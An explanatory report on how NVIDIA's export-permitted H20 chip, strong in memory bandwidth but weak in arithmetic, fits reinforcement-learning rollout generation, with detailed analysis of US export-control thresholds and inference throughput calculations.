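# Inference-strong, export-permitted chips as a resource for reinforcement learning

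## Which chips, and which part of training, are at issue?

AI chips are processors designed for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Developers use them to train a model, which means adjusting the billions of numbers (weights) that determine its output, and then to run it, which is called inference. Most of the leading chips come from NVIDIA, an American company. When the United States restricted exports of AI chips to China in 2022 and 2023, it based the limits mainly on arithmetic speed. NVIDIA responded with the H20, a chip for the Chinese market with about a seventh of the arithmetic speed of its H100 but larger and faster memory.

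A chip with those proportions is poor at pre-training, the first and traditionally the most expensive stage in making a language model, and much better at generating text. Developers now follow pre-training with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model generates many attempts at a problem and software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Does such a chip become valuable when much of training consists of generating text?

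RL, the training stage at issue, has large effects. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek applied RL alone to a pre-trained model and raised its accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 77.9%. RL's share of spending is less settled. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (Patel and AJ, 2025), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, still described laboratories' spending on RL as generally small compared with pre-training. A year later, SemiAnalysis credited RL with a major part of current models' coding ability.

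### From pre-training to reinforcement learning

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of existing text. Because the text already exists, the chips can compute predictions for every position in a passage at the same time. Software compares each prediction with the token that follows, computes gradients (the direction in which a small change to each weight would improve the predictions) and adjusts the weights in that direction. A chip uses each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens at once, so its arithmetic units stay busy and their speed usually limits how fast training runs. The chips also have to combine their gradients at every step, so developers connect them with very fast links.

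RL starts from a pre-trained model and a set of problems without worked solutions, so the system has to produce its own training material. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) divides such a system into a generator, which runs the model on the problems; an environment, which scores the results; and a trainer, which computes new weights and passes them back to the generator. One complete attempt at a problem is called a rollout.

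### One step of GRPO

The standard method among open-weight developers is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced and DeepSeek used again for R1. One example of a maths problem is to count the whole numbers from 1 to 100 that are divisible by 3 or by 5. The answer is 47.

The prompt goes to the generator, which produces eight rollouts. It draws each token at random from the probabilities the model assigns, so the attempts differ. Some add the 33 multiples of three to the 20 multiples of five and subtract the six numbers in both lists. Others omit the subtraction and end at 53. A short program compares each final answer with 47 and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the method DeepSeek used for R1's maths problems. Such checks need no AI chip, although some tasks require a second language model as judge.

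Suppose that three of the eight rollouts are correct. GRPO converts each reward *r* into an advantage *A*, which measures how far the rollout did better or worse than its group:

*A* = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation

Here the mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each wrong one about −0.77. The trainer then makes the tokens of the correct rollouts more probable and those of the wrong rollouts less probable. If only one attempt had succeeded, its advantage would have been 2.65, so a rare success has a larger effect on the weights. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the rollouts the chips generated have no effect. This is common. In one run by Chen and colleagues with the open model GLM-5, every rollout in the group passed on 55% of the problems on average.

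Two terms in the method restrain the weight update. The trainer computes the ratio ρ between the probability of the text under the weights it is adjusting and its probability under the weights that generated it. It then maximises, on average over the group,

min(ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*) − β*D*

The clip function holds ρ between its two bounds, so no single rollout can gain much from a very large change. *D* measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first RL stage because lower values cut off the gradients of many tokens and higher ones risked instability.

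The rollouts are complete when this calculation begins, so the trainer can process all their tokens in parallel, as in pre-training. Arithmetic speed is again the most important property of the hardware. The new weights then go to the generating chips, and the next step starts.

GRPO's predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, estimated the baseline for each reward with a second network, typically about as large as the model. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves much memory but requires several rollouts for every problem. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 per problem and *DeepSeek-R1* used 16. Chen and colleagues say 8 or 16 is usual, with 64 for a hard task such as writing low-level GPU code. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the version that used only RL, for 10,400 steps with 32 problems per step. At 16 rollouts per problem, that comes to about 5.3 million rollouts. DeepSeek generated them 8,192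 at a time, enough for 16 weight updates.

### Prefill, decode and the KV cache

Generating a rollout has two phases that place very different demands on a chip. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the input tokens in parallel, since they are all available from the start. Prefill is usually limited by the chip's arithmetic speed, which manufacturers state in teraFLOPS, or trillions of operations (such as multiplications and additions) per second.

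In decode, the chip produces output one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. For every token, it must fetch the model's weights from memory again. Its speed is therefore often limited by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second it can move between its memory and its processing cores. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, has about 15 gigabytes of weights. An H100 takes four to five milliseconds to fetch them and less than 0.02 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for one token, so its arithmetic units would be idle almost all the time if it generated only a single rollout.

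Operators reduce the waste by generating many rollouts together, so that one fetch of the weights serves all of them. But each rollout needs its own KV cache, which stores intermediate results about earlier tokens so that the chip does not have to recompute them. The chip must read this cache for every new token, and the cache grows with the text. The memory left after the weights and working data limits how many rollouts a chip can hold at once. Qwen3-8B's weights alone would leave about 65 gigabytes on an H100, 81 on an H20 and 126 on an H200.

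Maths training consists almost entirely of decode. R1's maths prompts averaged 122 tokens. The maths samples that DeepSeek later collected from a partly trained R1 averaged about 6,100, or roughly fifty tokens generated for each prompt token. The maximum length has also risen, from 1,024 tokens in *DeepSeekMath* to 32,768 in R1-Zero's training and 65,536 in its last phase.

Memory bandwidth matters less for some kinds of rollout generation. *ROLLART* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, describes agentic tasks, in which the model acts over many turns and receives new material after each one. Repairing a fault in a software project takes 30 to 50 turns, and prefill dominates such work because the chip has to process a growing history of files and error messages. The mix of tasks in a training run therefore affects how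 useful an H20 is for it.

### The chips compared

The H800 in the table below was NVIDIA's earlier version of the H100 for China, with slower links between chips. The H200 is a later version of the H100 with larger, faster memory.

| Chip | 16-bit arithmetic speed (teraFLOPS) | Memory size (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| H20 | 148 | 96 | 4.0 | 900 |
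| H800 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 400 |
| H100 | 989 | 80 | 3.35 | 900 |
| H200 | 989 | 141 | 4.8 | 900 |

The H100 and H200 rows are based on NVIDIA's product pages for those chips. Both pages list 1,979 teraFLOPS, which the chips reach only with "sparse" matrices, where they can skip values that are zero. A footnote in NVIDIA's H100 datasheet gives the speed without sparsity as half that. The table uses the halved figure because language-model training usually involves dense matrices. Comparing the H20's 148 teraFLOPS with 1,979 would make the ratio between the chips' speeds look twice as large as it is.

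The H20's figures come from weaker sources. A prospective buyer who could find no official specification asked for one on NVIDIA's developer forum (*Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*) and was referred to the sales team. The row therefore relies on Gao and colleagues, some of whom work at Alibaba and ran their experiments on H20s, and on the trade press. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* gives the same four numbers.

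Papers list two versions of the H800. The one in the table, which Gao and colleagues used, has the H100's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. Other papers list 756 teraFLOPS and 2 TB/s, which match the H100 that NVIDIA sells as a plug-in PCIe card. The H20 has about 20% more memory bandwidth than the first version and 100% more than the second.

A chip's arithmetic speed divided by its memory bandwidth is the number of operations it can perform in the time it takes to fetch one byte. This ratio is about 295 for the H100, 206 for the H200 and 37 for the H20. A chip with a low ratio is inference-strong. It leaves less of its arithmetic capacity unused during decode, but it is much slower at work that is mostly arithmetic, such as pre-training, where a developer would need nearly seven H20s to match the nominal speed of one H100.

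### Why the work can be divided

A developer can run all of RL on one set of chips. DeepSeek did so for R1, with H800s: when one phase ended, the software moved that phase's copy of the model out of the chips' memory to make room for the next. But the algorithm doesn't require the same chips to generate rollouts and compute weight updates. Rollouts are independent of one another, so the machines that generate them have no gradients to combine. They also need little contact with the machines that compute the updates, which receive text and its scores and send back new weights. A developer can therefore use one type of chip for rollouts and another for updates. Gao and colleagues did this, with H20s for most rollouts and H800s in a separate cluster for the updates.

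The two flows differ greatly in size. A single exchange between the model and its environment is between a few kilobytes and a few megabytes. The weights of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model, take up 61 gigabytes, and Gao and colleagues needed 29.6 seconds to send them between clusters over ordinary Ethernet and 9.4 seconds over a faster specialised network. The transfer would be many times larger for a frontier model, but it happens only once per update, whereas chips that compute an update together exchange data continually as they work.

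If the generator waits for every transfer, expensive chips sit idle. Most large systems therefore let it continue with slightly outdated weights while the trainer works, and discard rollouts that are too old. The best age limit is unsettled. Gao and colleagues found that a limit of one version balanced speed and stability, while Chen and colleagues allowed up to 16 steps in two of their runs. A looser limit makes it easier to combine chips of unequal speed but risks worse learning. A mixed fleet still needs chips with high arithmetic speed for the weight updates, and its owner needs a pre-trained model to start from.

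## Why did US export rules leave the H20 legal to sell?

NVIDIA set the H20's arithmetic speed about 1% below the relevant limit in the US export rules. The rules did not limit how fast a finished chip could read its memory. BIS, the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, revised its chip rules in October 2023 and December 2024, and the H20 remained legal after both.

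If a chip matches an entry on BIS's Commerce Control List, the exporter needs a licence to send it to the destinations named for that entry. For advanced AI chips bound for China, BIS reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial, so matching the main entry was close to a ban. A chip below that entry's limits could go to most Chinese buyers without a licence.

### October 2022: arithmetic speed and links between chips

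The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created entry 3A090 for advanced AI chips. The entry covered a chip only if it met two thresholds. Its arithmetic speed, in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers, had to reach 4,800, and it had to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second threshold counted traffic to and from chips "other than volatile memories", as quoted in the law firm Arent Fox's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). The drafters therefore considered memory traffic and excluded it. The exclusion applied to HBM, the stacked memory packaged with AI chips, because HBM is volatile, meaning it loses its contents when the power goes off.

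The rules restricted only chips that reached both limits, so NVIDIA could comply by slowing the links. The A800, announced in November 2022, was an A100 (the generation before the H100) with its links cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 followed in March 2023. Its arithmetic score was more than three times the limit, but its links also ran at 400 gigabytes per second.

Engineers can work around much of the inconvenience that slower links cause in pre-training. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in less than two months. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary by Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim, treats the H800 as equal in performance to the banned H100. According to Lin and Heim, the Commerce Department recognised its mistake within a month of the 2022 rule but took until October 2023 to correct it.

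### October 2023: TPP and performance density

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) corrected the earlier rule by removing the transfer-rate test from entry 3A090. The law firm Baker McKenzie and the National Law Review both describe the removal. The preamble is confusing on this point because BIS told a commenter that it was keeping the test, but the revised entry doesn't contain one. A version of the test remains in a lower-level entry, 3A991.

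Two quantities now decided whether 3A090 covered a chip. The first was total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate, in trillions per second, for multiplying two numbers and adding a third. The formula doubles this rate because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. In practice, TPP is the advertised speed in teraFLOPS times the bit length. In BIS's example, a chip reaches a TPP of 4,800 with either 300 teraFLOPS at 16 bits or 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. If a chip's number formats give different products, the highest counts, excluding speeds that depend on sparse matrices.

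The other quantity was performance density:

Performance density = TPP / applicable die area

A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. The applicable area, in square millimetres, counts only logic dies made with modern non-planar transistors. BIS added this test to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones of the same combined power.

| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
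|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

Data-centre chips under 3A090.a needed a licence for China. BIS created an exception for those under 3A090.b, which let the exporter notify BIS and wait 25 days for a decision.

The H100 performs 989 trillion dense operations per second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989 × 16 = 15,824, more than three times the limit of 4,800. That alone places it in 3A090.a. Its die measures 814 square millimetres, which gives a performance density of about 19.4, also far above the limit for that measure.

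The H20 performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits. Both give a TPP of 2,368, which is too low for the table rows that begin at 4,800 and 2,400. Only the two rows that begin at 1,600 could apply, and they require a performance density of at least 3.2. The H20's density is below 3.2 if its die is larger than 740 square millimetres (2,368 / 3.2). With a die the size of the H100's, its density would be 2.9.

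If the H20's TPP had been 32 points higher at the same performance density, the chip would have fallen under 3A090.b, and NVIDIA would have had to notify BIS before exporting it to China. *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2023) described the company as "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures. The article published the H20's specifications on 9 November, eight days before the new rule took general effect, and reported that NVIDIA already had samples.

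The performance density test did little to restrict the H20 because BIS had written it to catch small, efficient dies. The H20 combined a large die with slow arithmetic, which lowered its density, and buyers could still use many H20s together to get more computing power.

Neither formula includes memory bandwidth. The H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth than the H100 but the same TPP. Adding memory does not change the die area either, because only logic dies count toward it.

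| Chip | TPP | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Within 3A090 under the 2022 limits? | Within 3A090 under the 2023 limits? |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|---|
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 | 3.35 | Yes | Yes |
| H200 | 15,824 | 900 | 4.8 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 3.35 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4.0 | No | No |

On ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, a podcast episode from the summer of 2025, Heim explained that NVIDIA kept the H20's arithmetic performance under the new limits and raised its memory bandwidth, which BIS had not limited. The H20 has six stacks of HBM, while the H100 has five. Heim also mentioned rumours of an H20E with newer memory that might reach five terabytes per second or more. If its arithmetic performance were the same as the H20's, its TPP would still be 2,368.

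### December 2024: a limit on memory sold separately

By late 2024 BIS had a rule on memory bandwidth, but it did not cover the H20. A new paragraph in 3A090 required a licence for HBM stacks with a memory bandwidth density above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre of stack or package area. The paragraph excluded packages that combine HBM with a processor and whose main function is processing, such as the H20.

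The exemption made sense if the purpose was to stop Chinese companies building their own AI chips, but it was self-defeating if the purpose was to limit how much text they could generate. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, needs separate memory stacks to mount beside its processors, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, noted in April 2025 that nobody can take the memory out of an H20 and fit it to a Huawei chip. But a Chinese cloud company that could no longer have a domestic chip made with newly imported HBM could still buy the same kind of memory attached to an NVIDIA processor. Lin and Heim warned in RAND's commentary that such sales would let China bypass the memory control.

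BIS also took five months to impose the control after reports of the plan appeared in July 2024, and IFP says Huawei used that time to stockpile a year's worth of HBM. By Heim's figures, Huawei's Ascend 910C has a memory bandwidth of 3.2 terabytes per second, a fifth less than the H20's.

### The supercomputer rule

A separate provision could restrict H20s based on how they were used. Section 744.23 of the export regulations, added by the 2022 rule, requires a licence for certain items when the exporter knows they will go into a supercomputer in China. It covers many chips too slow for 3A090, including those in 3A991, where the thresholds are 8 trillion operations per second or 150 gigabytes per second of traffic with chips other than volatile memory. The H20 exceeds both many times over.

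BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaFLOPS of 64-bit computing capacity, or 200 petaFLOPS of 32-bit capacity, within 41,600 cubic feet. (One petaFLOPS is 1,000 teraFLOPS.) IFP took the H20's speed as 74 teraFLOPS and divided:

200,000 / 74 ≈ 2,700 chips

It then estimated that the chips, at eight per server and four servers per rack, would fill 85 racks. With aisles, the racks would occupy about 15,300 cubic feet, well under half the maximum.

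The 74 teraFLOPS figure is for TF32, an NVIDIA format with the range of a 32-bit number but less precision. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic the H20 reaches 44 teraFLOPS, which raises the threshold to about 4,500 chips. The wording in BIS's definition is "single-precision (32-bit)", so an exporter could argue for the higher threshold. In a scaled-up version of IFP's layout, 4,500 chips would still fit in about 26,000 cubic feet. On either reading, a cluster of several thousand H20s in standard racks counts as a supercomputer, and large AI developers routinely build clusters of that size.

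ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth of H20s, or roughly 1.3 million chips at about $12,000 each. By IFP's estimate, the buyers would have had to spread them over nearly 500 sites to keep each site below 2,700 chips. IFP thought this implausible because companies gain so much from large clusters.

This argument is strong for pre-training but weaker for RL, because the machines that generate rollouts need little contact with one another. BIS has said that it does not count computers linked over long distances through the internet as a supercomputer. A company could therefore divide rollout generation among smaller sites more easily than pre-training, though it would lose the savings of a large data centre.

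IFP's evidence of a past violation is suggestive but incomplete. Tencent's published code for its Hunyuan-Large model mentions H20s, but the instructions are for fine-tuning, a later and much smaller job than the original training. IFP calculated that training the whole model on fewer than 2,700 H20s would have taken four to nine months, and inferred that Tencent probably had a larger cluster.

The supercomputer rule was also difficult to enforce, because someone has to find out what a customer has built, whereas an exporter can check a chip against a TPP limit using only its datasheet. The rule applies when an exporter has "knowledge", which in export law includes awareness that something is highly probable. One commenter told BIS that a Chinese operator could start below the threshold and expand later without telling its supplier. BIS answered that exporters should assess the information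 they receive in the normal course of business, and that it did not expect them to collect a statement from every computer user in China.

### A choice about training, then a delay

In 2022, BIS justified its controls by citing China's use of advanced computing for military planning, weapons design and the surveillance of its citizens. Surveillance and military planning consist largely of running trained AI systems, so the stated concerns covered inference as well as training.

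The technical limits in the 2023 rule focused on training. BIS said it revised 3A090 to ensure control of chips "for AI training". It justified the lower tier, 3A090.b, by saying that a well-resourced buyer could train large systems with such chips. It also asked the public which other chips would raise no concern about large-scale training. The preamble mentions the "deployment" of AI models too, but BIS included no measure aimed at it.

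BIS chose to focus on arithmetic speed. It can hardly have overlooked memory bandwidth, since the 2022 text excluded memory traffic by name. Chris Miller, the author of a history of the chip industry, said on ChinaTalk that a government looks at arithmetic speed if it wants to stop the training of advanced models, and at memory bandwidth if it wants to constrain inference. In October 2023 these still seemed to be separate aims. Reasoning models trained with large amounts of RL, such as OpenAI's o1, appeared in 2024, and IFP agrees that inference had not been a large part of frontier development when BIS set its limits. The 2023 limits did not allow for text generation becoming a substantial part of training.

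That explanation does not cover 2024. NVIDIA sold the H20 all year, and by December BIS considered memory bandwidth important enough to restrict HBM. Heim said on ChinaTalk that many officials in the Biden administration wanted to act against the H20 but failed to because too many parties had a stake, opinions differed and time ran out. This is a single account from an outside researcher who supported a ban, but it fits the sequence of events better than an oversight would. In January 2025 the outgoing administration issued further rules on chip smuggling, Chinese-owned data centres abroad and the foundries that make AI chips. The H20 stayed on sale until April, when the new administration imposed a licence requirement and, according to IFP, cited the supercomputer rule.

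## When does an H20 generate text faster than an H100?

An H20 can generate text about 20% faster than an H100 when both chips spend most of their time reading memory. When arithmetic takes longer than reading memory, the H100 is faster, by a factor of up to 6.7. Which case applies depends mainly on how many rollouts a chip handles at once, how long they are, and the model's architecture.

### Where the 20% figure comes from

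The claim that an H20 generates text faster than an H100 goes back to November 2023, when Patel and colleagues published the H20's specifications and called it "over 20% faster than the H100 in LLM inference" (an LLM is a large language model). The free part of their article does not specify a model, a batch size (the number of texts a chip generates together) or a context length (the number of tokens, prompt included, the model must take into account). NVIDIA had only product samples then, so the figure was probably projected from the specifications, not independently tested. It is close to the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths, 4.0 / 3.35 = 1.19.

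In March 2025, Somala wrote in *Ban the H20*, a guest post on ChinaTalk, that the H20 had 20% more tokens per second than the H100 at peak and 25% less delay between tokens "at low batch sizes". Higher bandwidth alone would reduce the delay by only 16%, so a 25% reduction would require some further advantage. A month later, IFP stated in *The H20 Problem* that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference, without limiting the claim to low batch sizes, and cited only the 2023 article.

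The claim became looser as the debate went on. When national security veterans wrote to the Commerce Secretary in 2025 to oppose H20 sales, Landes wrote in *Behind Nvidia's H20 Chip Drama* that the H20 outperformed higher-ranked chips on critical inference tasks. In December, McGuire wrote in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, that memory bandwidth is "often more important than TPP" for inference. He attributed this partly to the need for chips to communicate with one another, but that depends on the links between chips, which are separate from memory bandwidth.

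The technology site BestHub describes a test that states its conditions. The test compared single chips running Llama2-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, with 16-bit numbers and a batch size of 16. Averaged over three combinations of input and output length, the H20 was 1.1 times as fast as the H100, though it was slower at prefill and faster at decode. BestHub republishes other people's articles and the origin of the test is unclear, but the result is what one would expect from the chips' specifications for such a small batch.

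### The limits set by bandwidth and arithmetic

Suppose a chip is generating *B* rollouts together. In each decode step it adds one token to every rollout. It has to read the weights and the KV caches from memory, and it has to do the arithmetic for *B* tokens. If it does both at the same time and without any waste, the slower of the two determines how long the step takes:

time per step = max(bytes read / memory bandwidth, operations / arithmetic speed)

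Start with the weights and ignore the cache. A model with *P* parameters stored in 16 bits takes up 2*P* bytes, and the chip reads them once per step however many rollouts there are. It performs about two operations per parameter for each token, a multiplication and an addition, so the whole batch needs 2*PB* operations. Writing *W* for memory bandwidth and *C* for arithmetic speed, the two times are equal when

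2*P* / *W* = 2*PB* / *C*, or *B* = *C* / *W*

The size of the model cancels out, and the limit is simply the chip's ratio of arithmetic speed to bandwidth: 37 for the H20 and 295 for the H100. Below a batch size of 37, both chips are waiting for memory and the H20 is 19% faster. Above 37 the H20 has no arithmetic to spare, so each additional rollout makes its steps longer, while the H100 can still add rollouts at almost no cost. The H100 overtakes when the H20's arithmetic takes as long as the H100's reading:

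2*PB* / 148 = 2*P* / 3.35, or *B* = 148 / 3.35 ≈ 44

The table applies this to a 32-billion-parameter model on a single chip.

| Batch size | H20 (tokens per second) | H100 (tokens per second) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 1,000 | 840 |
| 44 | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| 128 | 2,300 | 6,700 |
| 295 | 2,300 | 15,400 |

Batches are often small in commercial services, because users want quick answers and requests arrive unevenly. Akash Network, a cloud-computing company, estimates that a chip serving real chat traffic usually processes about 20 tokens at once. Somala says chips typically use about 10% of their arithmetic capacity when generating tokens. A tenth of an H100's capacity is 99 teraFLOPS, which is less than the H20's total capacity.

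In RL, by contrast, nobody is waiting for an individual rollout. DeepSeek generated R1-Zero's rollouts 8,192 at a time, and a developer can put as many on each chip as its memory will hold. If the chips had to read only the weights, the H100 would therefore be much faster.

### Adding the KV cache

Including the cache changes the result because each rollout has its own. A larger batch spreads the time spent reading the weights over more rollouts, but it doesn't reduce the time spent reading each rollout's cache.

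Qwen3-32B, the mid-sized Alibaba model, has 64 layers. For every token, each layer stores a key and a value (the two kinds of data that later tokens look up) for 8 "KV heads", and each key or value consists of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token of context takes up

64 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 262,144 bytes

StepFun's *Step-3 is Large yet Affordable* (2025), a technical report from a Chinese AI developer, lists 1.07 billion bytes for the same model at 8,192 tokens with 8-bit numbers. That is half as many bytes per token, as expected.

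On eight chips, the model's weights take up 64 gigabytes in total, which leaves 704 gigabytes for caches on H20s and 576 on H100s. The next table assumes that caches fill all of this remaining memory. It compares a context of 32,768 tokens, the maximum length for most of R1-Zero's training, with one of 1,024.

| | Eight H20s | Eight H100s |
|---|---:|---:|
| **32,768 tokens of context** | | |
| Rollouts in memory | 81 | 67 |
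| Time to read memory (ms) | 24 | 24 |
| Time for arithmetic (ms) | 4 | 0.5 |
| Ceiling (tokens per second) | 3,400 | 2,800 |
| **1,024 tokens of context** | | |
| Rollouts in memory | 2,622 | 2,145 |
| Time to read memory (ms) | 24 | 24 |
| Time for arithmetic (ms) | 142 | 17 |
| Ceiling (tokens per second) | 18,500 | 90,000 |

These ceilings assume that the chips reach their advertised speeds, lose no time exchanging data and need no memory for anything else. The arithmetic times count only the two operations per parameter. Including the work of looking up cached tokens would roughly double the arithmetic times at 32,768 tokens, but they would still be far below the reading time. At 1,024 tokens, it would lower the H20s' ceiling by about 3%.

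Both chips take about 24 milliseconds to read their whole memory, since the H20 has about 20% more memory and about 20% more bandwidth than the H100. At long context, a step takes the same time on both, but the H20s generate 21% more tokens because they hold 81 rollouts to the H100s' 67. This is close to the original claim. At short context, the H20s again hold more rollouts, but the arithmetic for each step takes them 142 milliseconds, so the H100s generate tokens almost five times as fast.

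With memory full, the two sets of chips have the same speed ceiling at an average context of about 6,000 tokens. Context here means the text a rollout has accumulated so far. A rollout with a short prompt grows steadily from almost nothing, so its average context is about half its final length, and the chips would roughly break even if every rollout ended at 12,000 tokens. R1's maths samples averaged about 6,100 tokens. At half that length, the H100s' ceiling would be about 1.8 times the H20s'. The real difference would be smaller, because long rollouts occupy the chips for longer and so make up more of the text in memory at any moment. The trend towards longer reasoning favours the H20, but on this calculation an average rollout from early 2025 was still too short for the H20 to be faster.

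### Batches that shrink and prompts that grow

A developer cannot always keep the memory full. If the system must finish every rollout before it updates the weights, the batch shrinks as the shorter rollouts end. *TIDE* (Jacob, Borjigin-Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this with an 8-billion-parameter model on the DAPO Math problem set. One rollout in a hundred was longer than 20,000 tokens, and the longest had 28,000. On eight H200s, the system reached 84% of the decode speed that full batches would have allowed.

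The H20 suits the last rollouts of a step both because they are few and because they have long contexts. But a developer can keep batches larger, which reduces the H20's advantage. Jacob and colleagues did this by moving the unfinished rollouts onto fewer chips and letting the other chips begin training. Letting the generator start new rollouts before the old ones finish has a similar effect.

The H100 is faster at prefill under almost all conditions, because even a single long prompt works like a very large batch. For a new 10,000-token input to Qwen3-32B, prefill would take at least 0.54 seconds on eight H20s and 0.08 seconds on eight H100s.

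In the long-context example with 32,768 tokens, the H20s take about 0.06 milliseconds less than the H100s per output token, but about 0.05 milliseconds more per new input token, or somewhat more than that if the input is itself long. The H20's advantage therefore disappears once the model has to read roughly one new token for every token it writes. R1's maths training was far from that point, with about fifty tokens written for each one read. In agentic tasks, the files and error messages can easily exceed what the model writes, although software that keeps the cache between turns avoids processing the earlier history again.

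### How the model's design changes the comparison

The benefit of more memory varies by model. The H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic speed, but the H200 has more memory and higher bandwidth. In SemiAnalysis' public test *Llama 3.3 70B — H100 vs H200*, the H200 produced 79% more tokens per chip when each user received 38 tokens a second. In a SemiAnalysis test of another open model, gpt-oss 120B, the gain was only 7% at 90 tokens a second per user. Neither test includes the H20, but the difference between the results shows that a single percentage for "inference" can be a poor guide to a chip's advantage on a given model.

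For the H20, the most important feature of a model is how many operations it performs on each byte of cache. Qwen3-32B uses grouped-query attention, in which several query heads (parts of a layer that each look up earlier tokens differently) share one KV head. It has 64 query heads and 8 KV heads, so the chip uses each cached number eight times, which amounts to about 8 operations per byte. An H20 can perform 37 operations in the time it takes to read a byte, so most of its arithmetic capacity goes unused.

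DeepSeek's models use multi-head latent attention (MLA), which compresses the cache. Each layer stores 576 numbers per token, compared with 2,048 in Qwen3-32B, and all 128 query heads use the same compressed data. *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* (2025) gives three reasons why MLA needs so many operations per byte: the model keeps only one compressed entry, uses it as both key and value, and has many query heads. According to *NVFP4-MLA* (2026), DeepSeek's version needs 4.25 times as many operations as grouped-query attention with 8 KV heads and the same number of query heads, while its cached data is about 3.56 times smaller. That works out to about 15 times as many operations per byte.

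In *GQLA*, Meng and Pan (2026) estimate that MLA performs about 242 operations per byte read from memory when using 16-bit numbers. The H100 can perform 295 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so MLA closely matches its balance of compute and memory bandwidth. On the H20, the arithmetic would take more than six times as long as the reading.

Meng and Pan also compared an H800, which has the same arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth as an H100, with an H20-3e, an H20 with faster memory (4.8 terabytes per second). They timed only the attention calculation, for a batch of 128 and a context of 8,192 tokens. With MLA, the H800 was 5.5 times as fast. With grouped-query attention, the H20-3e was 35% faster. When they simulated splitting the work across eight chips, each chip had fewer query heads, and MLA needed only about 30 operations per byte, which the H20-3e should have been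 able to handle. The H800 was still more than three times as fast, so software efficiency mattered as well as the specifications.

These results contradict part of Somala's case against the H20. He accepted that MLA makes arithmetic the limit at short and medium contexts, but argued that memory remains the limit at long contexts, which would help chips with less arithmetic. On an H20, a longer context doesn't make memory the limit, because the operations on an MLA cache grow in proportion to its size. The ratio stays at 242 operations per byte unless the operator splits the query heads among chips.

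Engineers who run DeepSeek's models on H20s have therefore concentrated on speeding up arithmetic. LMSYS's *Together with SGLang* (2025) describes a service that runs DeepSeek-R1 on H20s, with new software routines for attention and matrix multiplication that raise the arithmetic speed the chips achieve. Each server generated 5,700 tokens per second for inputs of 4,096 tokens. StepFun's operation counts for DeepSeek-V3, on which R1 is based, imply a ceiling of about 16,000 tokens per second for eight H20s using 8-bit numbers. Even a well-tuned system thus reached only about a third of the ceiling, so ceilings like those in the tables above are more useful for comparing chips than for predicting output.

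StepFun compared the theoretical cost of decoding on four types of chip, including the H20 and the H800. The H20 was the cheapest for Qwen3-235B, a large Alibaba model with grouped-query attention, and the H800 was the cheapest for DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3-235B activates 40% fewer parameters per token than DeepSeek-V3, but its decoding cost was only 10% lower.

Both of those are mixture-of-experts models, which divide most of their weights into "experts" and use only a few for each token. Qwen3-235B uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters per token. Different tokens need different experts, so a chip processing a reasonably large batch has to read nearly all the parameters, but it does arithmetic with only a small fraction of them for each token. Counting only the weights, the H20 becomes limited by arithmetic at a batch size of about 400, compared with 37 for a dense model, and the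 H100 becomes faster at about 470, compared with 44.

The H20's larger memory is also more valuable for these models because of their size. With 8-bit numbers and 32,768 tokens of context, eight H20s could hold 169 rollouts of Qwen3-235B, compared with 128 for eight H100s, which raises the H20s' ideal lead to about 31%. At 8 bits, DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion parameters fit into eight H20s but not eight H100s.

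Large operators can reverse part of this effect by spreading the experts over many chips. Each expert then receives tokens from a much larger pool of rollouts, and arithmetic throughput becomes the limit again. StepFun also runs attention and the experts on separate chips. With that design, an operator could use H20s for grouped-query attention and chips with higher arithmetic throughput for the experts, which would make a mixed fleet useful within decode.

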